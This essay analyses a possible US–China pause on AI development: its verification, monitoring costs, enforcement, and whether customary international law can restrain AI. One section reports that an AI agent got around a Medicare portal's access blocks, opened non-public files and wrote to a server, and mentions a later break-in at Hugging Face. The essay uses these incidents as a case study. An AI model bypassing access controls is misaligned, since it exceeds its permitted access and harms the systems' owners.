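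The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites without trusting each other, so distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. Sacks's argument about verification is stronger, at least for now. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has assessed AI risks for the US government, told Shapira that current technology could not confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

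That could change if governments paid for the research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) sets out workable ways to verify some agreements and argues that research now would make these methods cheaper and ease worries about security. But Harack expects severe political obstacles to rules on mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

### What Plan A proposes

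*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in July, sets out a detailed scenario for a deal between the two countries. It calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They let AI advance under joint limits until it matches the best human experts, pause there in 2035, and restart in 2040. During the pause, vast numbers of these expert-level systems work on alignment.

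Plan A would allow far more development than the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would also require developers to publish their research so that companies in other countries could catch up. The planners put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how each country would track its new and existing chips and keep them in data centres that the other could audit, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

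The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners estimate it would cost single-digit billions for the first equipment, and then perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

The planners want to finish within a decade or two because they expect any such deal to weaken over time. New START lapsed, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous system on a university's computers, auditing large data centres will not be enough.

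### How long would each side have to respond?

A country that pauses needs time to react if the other secretly carries on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how this time changes during a pause, using a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered.

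Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6% in Gan's example, so it slows as the follower catches up. At the start it provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to make up its six-month lag, because it would have to make most of the final progress itself.

In a simplified version, the gap starts at G, and each month the follower's own research closes a constant amount *a* while diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap. The follower then catches up in ln(1 + δG/*a*)/δ months, so it catches up sooner if its own research is faster.

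Growing compute speeds up that research. In Gan's example, each country's compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day, while the leader has not advanced. The follower's catch-up time is 12 months if it cheats on the first day, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

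The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan then assigns values to each country's payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to a country. Control over AI is worth 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one races and 40% if both do.

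| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Any higher chance makes cheating worse than complying, so inspectors can deter a breach even if they would probably not discover it in time.

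If inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32% when *m* is 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the rate required.

In the example, monitoring that makes *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. An agreement is possible only if that much monitoring is enough to deter cheating. The minimum needed to deter cheating equals this maximum when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

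| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. By then nobody has cheated, and the follower is as far behind as when the pause began.

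Some changes would make the agreement last longer. If both countries did as much safety research as the leader and could verify it, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause would fall by about a third. Pausing would then be worth more, making cheating less tempting and monitoring easier to afford. The agreement would last through month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last through month 31.8. By then, too little of the three-year pause would remain for a country that cheated to catch up.

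If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. The agreement would last only through month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart, or if compute doubled every three months.

### What this implies for Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than any of these periods. Extending Gan's formulas to a pause of that length gives a catch-up time of little more than a month near the end. For the agreement to last the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

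Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries, because it involves publishing research and letting others catch up. In Gan's model, a narrower gap usually makes an agreement harder to sustain. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. If the two were also equal in capability, an agreement would depend on how large a secret lead had to be to prove decisive. A threshold of six months would rule out an agreement, while a threshold of 12 months would allow one through month 12.4.

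Kokotajlo sees the same danger in growing compute. He told Rodriguez that if the deal broke down, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He therefore wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails.

Another possible answer in Plan A is to keep new chips away from a government that cheats. Gan assumes that a secret programme can grow along with its country's compute. If auditors know where nearly all the new chips are, a secret project would be limited to the chips it hid at the start, and only better algorithms would speed it up. The window would then shrink much more slowly than in Gan's example. A government could still openly take over its audited data centres. The other side would know at once but, late in the pause, would have very little time to act.

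### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control, and the results are sensitive to them. If the leader would win 60% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from a pause, and the agreement lasts only to month 2.9. If the leader would win 45%, it lasts to month 25.7. This supports part of Beijing's complaint, since a pause that preserves an American advantage gives China less reason to comply.

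For the agreement to last, governments have to think a race dangerous enough to justify paying for inspections, but not so dangerous that they would refuse to return to it. Gan's payoffs use a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but his simulation of AI development, which draws on estimates by the AI Futures Project, gives 80%. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. At a 28% risk, a pause is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

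The model may overstate how much a state would gain by cheating. Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that stays paused for all three years and then restarts still reaches expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because it allows a damaging cyberattack.

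But a 32% chance of detection is a low standard when the outcome could be catastrophic. A government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. To catch 90% of cheats within the first window, inspectors would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the pause.

The assumed six-month lag seems reasonable. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* expected China to reach dangerous capabilities in about six months. Some commentators had declared America's lead gone when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but the article pointed out that Moonshot itself did not place the model at the frontier.

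Gan's model also has only two countries, which avoids the free-riding that limits large treaties. A real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips or cloud services. Even with only two countries, an agreement that both would keep is just one possible outcome. Both could also keep racing, because neither gains by pausing alone.

Perhaps Gan's most important omission is the risk, described by Coe and Vaynman, that inspectors will learn something useful for an attack. Gan counts only the money that monitoring requires. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that better AI tools help inspectors find violations, but also help them infer secrets from the same data. If the price of monitoring halves, the security risk may therefore not fall as much. The article adds that a country expecting a large lead to bring it lasting dominance would have no reason to accept monitoring.

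### How governments could lose the option

In Gan's account, countries can still monitor AI when their pause begins. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the institute behind the Scher draft, doubts that this will remain true. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could undo each one. The 15 ways fall into four groups.

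| What goes wrong | Examples | Could governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of hardware | Smuggled chips, chip factories in many countries | With difficulty |
| Limits on training stop working | More efficient algorithms | Almost impossible |
| | Training spread across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Dangerous models exist | A developer trains one, or someone releases it | Almost impossible |
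| Politics gets in the way | States refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Yes |

A frontier model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips as well as large data centres. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, even if the original model seems harmless.

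Algorithms may also be improving much faster than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite. Barnett gives estimates of up to sixtyfold, and at that rate a limit on training would be out of date within months.

A government that agrees with Sacks and refuses inspections in 2026 could reverse that decision fairly easily in 2029, but by then there might be too many hidden chips and copied models for inspections to work.

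Barnett recommends steps that would keep the option open without halting anything. Governments could register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, fund monitoring technology and exchange information with their rivals. They could also encourage small buyers to rent computing power online, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres.

Nobody can know in advance where the point of no return is, so Barnett advises acting early. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution, and it is more persuasive for cheap measures such as a chip register than for expensive ones. Some of the steps may also conflict. Barnett favours export controls to stop chip-making equipment from spreading to more countries, but these controls make Beijing more suspicious of containment and give China another reason to build its own factories.

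Harris thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to lead to direct talks between Trump and Xi. Such a crisis might leave no time to prepare, and the two leaders would then have to rely on whatever monitoring already existed.

### Answering a breach

The simplest response to cheating is to resume development. It needs no court or allies, and the country that restarts does not have to publish its evidence. In Gan's main example the threat is believable, because restarting is worth 1.0 to the country that caught the cheat and waiting only 0.6. But resuming development restarts the race, with more compute on both sides.

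Sanctions, such as trade restrictions, carry less risk of catastrophe but work slowly. With only two countries, whichever one imposes sanctions would get much of the benefit, so it would have less reason to leave enforcement to others. However, China could restrict trade in return. Sanctions also rarely change a great power's policy within six months, and two years into Gan's pause a cheat needs less time than that to catch up. They seem better suited to lesser violations, such as turning away an inspector.

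Denying chips to a violator directly limits what it can do. But the United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, so threatening to restrict them would add little. A deal that allowed more sales would give the United States something to withdraw, but chips already delivered would keep working.

It may also gain less time than expected. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion, for example by protecting research secrets, lengthens it to 14.9 months. Plan A would instead increase diffusion by publishing the research.

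Plan A's chips would eventually contain software that lets either country halt them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A halt would take effect within moments, even on chips already in use, and would probably do less harm than a military strike. But the software would also let either government shut down much of the other's economy, by mistake or as blackmail. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by the mid-2030s, so stopping the AI systems would stop most of the country's work.

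AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a balance it calls "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each country could destroy the other's compute but would expect to lose its own in return.

Some strategists would go further and threaten to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI projects. Arnold (2025) thinks in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than its supporters admit, because a state must see what its rival is building before it can decide to strike. Barnett expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would also be willing to enforce the rules. They may be willing to do so against a small country, but an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, which a leader might fear more than the AI.

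Threats this extreme are also a poor response to ambiguous evidence. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan describes the monitoring and the stalemate in detail but includes almost nothing about how the two countries would make decisions (*AI 2040*). Most disputes would probably start with something small, such as a missing shipment of chips or a training run larger than its owner declared. A government that could only ignore the problem or shut down its rival's computers would usually ignore it. The parties would need milder penalties and a way to choose among them that the accused country could not veto.

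## Can customary law restrain AI?

Customary law binds the United States and China even if they never agree on a treaty about AI. Existing custom probably obliges them to take some care to prevent AI systems on their territory from seriously harming other countries, though governments and scholars dispute how far this duty extends. A new customary ban on building superintelligence is much less likely, at least in the near future.

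### The duty to prevent harm abroad

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Canada had to pay compensation, although a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal could order this only because Canada had agreed to arbitration in a 1935 treaty.

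The International Court of Justice stated the duty more broadly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, whoever had laid them. It said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Albania did not pay the compensation the Court ordered for more than forty years.

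This kind of duty requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent harm, a standard that lawyers call due diligence. A state that takes such care does not breach the duty even if harm occurs.

The Court explained what this involves in July 2025, when it answered a request from the UN General Assembly about climate change. Its answer, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), is not binding but carries a lot of weight. The Court applied the duty to the climate, which the combined emissions of all states are changing. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, as at Trail.

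According to the Court, a diligent state regulates both public bodies and private companies, and enforces the rules. It looks for scientific evidence of danger, assesses the risks of major projects, and sometimes has to notify and consult other states. A state must take more care when harm is more likely or would be more serious, and when it has the resources to do more. It cannot ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain.

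If the same standard applied to AI, the United States and China would have to meet its strictest version. Neither could excuse itself by saying that its companies were only some of those racing to develop AI, because the Court held that the duty covers harm to which many states contribute.

### When a state answers for a company

A state is responsible for what its ministries, police and armed forces do. It is normally responsible for what a company does only if the company exercises government powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. The United States would therefore be responsible for an AI attack that it ordered a contractor to carry out on another country, but not for every mistake a commercial AI agent makes.

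A state can breach its own duty by failing to regulate private companies. In the climate case, some governments argued that they were not responsible for private emissions. The Court replied that if the breach is the state's own failure to regulate, the question of whether private emissions can be attributed to the state does not arise. This is probably the most useful part of the opinion for AI, since companies build the most advanced systems.

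The Court added that a state can be responsible for a breach even if no damage has occurred. Compensation, however, requires damage and a sufficiently direct and certain link between it and the breach.

### Does the duty cover cyber operations and AI?

The climate opinion concerns environmental harm, not harms such as an AI agent breaking into a computer. But Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that two customary duties already apply to AI.

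| | Corfu Channel duty | No-harm duty |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must try to prevent | Acts that violate other states' rights | Significant harm to people, property or the environment abroad, even from lawful activities |
| When the duty applies | The state knew or should have known about the act | There is a risk of such harm |
| How bad the harm must be | No set minimum | More than detectable, but not necessarily serious |

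Coco and Dias think a state should often have known about the danger, because it is well documented that AI can fail in situations it was not trained for. They also point out that the no-harm duty grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, well before governments worried about the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only physical effects, but Coco and Dias find enough state practice to extend the duty to some non-physical harms.

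They hold that a state breaches either duty only after the harm has happened, whereas the Court holds that a breach needs no damage. The Court's view matters a good deal for AI, because finding a breach only after a catastrophic accident would be far too late.

The main sceptic is Kenny (2023), who argues in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* that due diligence describes how carefully a state must perform some other duty and is not a duty in itself. In the Corfu Channel case, that other duty was to let ships pass safely through coastal waters. Kenny finds no equivalent duty for cyber operations. In 2021 a UN group of experts from 25 states, including the United States, Russia and China, called due diligence in cyberspace a voluntary, non-binding norm. Kenny also knows of no government that has acted against a cyber operation because it thought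 the law required it to.

An article in Just Security replies, in effect, that international law is neutral about technology and already applies to AI. That is true of rules such as the ban on using force, but it doesn't address Kenny's doubt that a general duty of care exists.

Governments are split too. *Due diligence*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists 12 states that regard the duty as binding in cyberspace, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada describe it as voluntary. China said in 2021 that no state "shall" knowingly allow such use of its territory, which sounds like a duty, but it did not say in that statement that the duty comes from law.

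Support for a binding duty has grown since Kenny wrote. The African Union, which has 55 members, and Austria both endorsed one in 2024. This weakens his claim that too few states accept the duty as law, but he still seems right that states have done little to act on it.

The International Law Commission began studying due diligence in 2025. Penelope Ridings, who leads the work, asked in a lecture at Cambridge University's international law centre (LCIL) whether the climate opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm other states. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, warned fellow Commission members against treating environmental law as a template for everything else. An answer may take years, since Ridings is still collecting examples of state practice for her second report.

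In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm may be irreversible. They call the precautionary principle a general principle of law, so their argument depends less on what states have done about AI.

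Four months later, the Court gave precaution a smaller role, as a guide to how much care an existing duty requires. The right to life is a firmer basis, but states disagree about how far they must protect the lives of people abroad. The Court also had a scientific consensus about the climate to rely on, but Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no such consensus about extinction from AI.

### The Medicare breach as a test

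On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the blocks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and emailed a public mailbox to tell the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

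There is no sign that the US government ordered any of this. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have to show that the US government failed in its own duty of care. The two governments might not agree that this duty exists, since Australia regards it as binding and the United States has endorsed a report that calls it voluntary.

Australia's own statement of the law would also weaken its case. In 2020 it said that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of a wrongful act coming from its territory and able to stop it. OpenAI itself did not notice the breach until August, when it was over, so the US government can hardly have been aware of it in time. Australia would do better to argue, as Austria does, that the duty also covers what a state should have known.

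Even then, the best-known warning came a month after the Medicare breach, in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The United States would find it harder to plead ignorance if something similar happened now.

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the 2021 UN report imposes no duty to monitor everything. Reasonable steps to show diligence might include making companies isolate risky tests from the live internet, keep records of what their agents do, and report break-ins quickly enough for the government to warn the country affected. Austria regards informing the injured state as the minimum. The Court expects governments to assess risks as well as punish offenders, so it might not be enough for the United States to reply that hacking is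 already a crime there.

The harm was probably not significant. By the International Law Commission's standard, significant harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property. The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Australia would have a much stronger case if an agent had stopped payments to hospitals. The Czech Republic, for example, says that serious harm to critical infrastructure can count even without physical damage.

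The Corfu Channel duty has no set minimum of harm, so Australia could try to avoid this problem by arguing that the agent's intrusion violated its sovereignty. But states disagree about whether entering a foreign government's computers without damaging them violates sovereignty.

If Australia did prove a breach, it could ask for an apology, assurances against a repeat, and compensation for losses such as the cost of investigating. It could not take the case to the International Court of Justice unless the United States agreed, because the United States stopped accepting the Court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia could also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make another state comply with the law, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Few governments would do that to a close ally over a minor breach.

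Prime Minister Anthony Albanese instead complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime and whether Australian law is adequate. National law may well be the quicker remedy, but if governments blame only the company in such cases, they do not build up the state practice that would strengthen a customary duty.

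Governments have also held back from making claims after far greater harm. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union did not admit the accident until Sweden had detected the radiation. No country brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union.

### Could a ban on superintelligence become custom?

A customary ban on superintelligence would need a general practice that states accept as law. Nobody has built it, but that counts as practice only if states are deliberately holding back, and most could not build it anyway. The United States and China are the most able to build it, and both let their companies develop increasingly capable systems. Druzin and colleagues themselves observe that existing regulation does not address the risk of extinction.

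There is no *opinio juris* either, because no government says that international law already forbids superintelligence. Thousands of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition in October 2025, but the opinions of private individuals cannot create custom, and a call for a new ban suggests that none exists yet.

The United States and China would probably both object to a customary rule restraining AI. American politicians and Chinese officials have already rejected proposals to slow its development. If only one country objected, it could be exempt as a persistent objector, but if both did, the rule would probably not form. A peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide, allows no such exemption, but it needs even wider acceptance than ordinary custom.

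A breach would also be hard to detect. A company could train the system in an ordinary-looking data centre, and its own staff might not know how capable it was until training finished. Custom can survive an occasional breach, but a single violation of this ban might cause the disaster.

"No superintelligence" sounds like the kind of simple rule that Barrett thinks custom can support, but nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins. A limit on computation, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would be clearer but would need frequent changes, which custom cannot provide.

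### Human control of nuclear weapons

A rule that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons has better prospects. It needs no technical threshold, and no nuclear power openly claims a right to leave the decision to a machine. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed human control and, as far as anyone knows, practise it.

A customary rule against automated nuclear launch lacks one element, the belief that the law requires a human decision. The four governments made political statements, and each has its own good reasons not to hand the decision to a machine. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that decades without nuclear use had not created a ban, largely because the nuclear powers insisted on their right to use the weapons. They have not claimed a right to automate launch, so they could supply the missing element fairly easily by saying that international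 law requires a human decision.

Making the rule law would not make breaches easier to detect. The rule is also narrow and would not slow AI development in general.

### How quickly could a new rule form?

Coastal states took about thirty years to turn Chile's 200-mile claim into law, with most of the change coming in the last ten. Customary law on satellites formed within a few years because hardly anyone objected, but even then a UN resolution was not enough by itself.

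Cyber operations are probably the closest comparison to AI. States endorsed a voluntary norm of due diligence in 2015, and 11 years later they still disagree about whether it is law. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did not stop it, which would leave about four years for a customary rule to form.

A disaster could speed up the formation of customary law, but governments in a hurry might well choose a treaty. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a convention that requires states to notify others quickly of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects. Custom would have been too slow to settle who must report what, and to whom.

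A general duty to warn other countries about dangerous AI incidents might still become customary law. The duty is simple, it has a precedent in the Corfu Channel case, and the affected country would often discover a failure to warn, as Australia did. The incident channel between the United States and China could provide some of the practice, but this would count only if other states knew about the warnings and the two governments said they gave them because the law required it.
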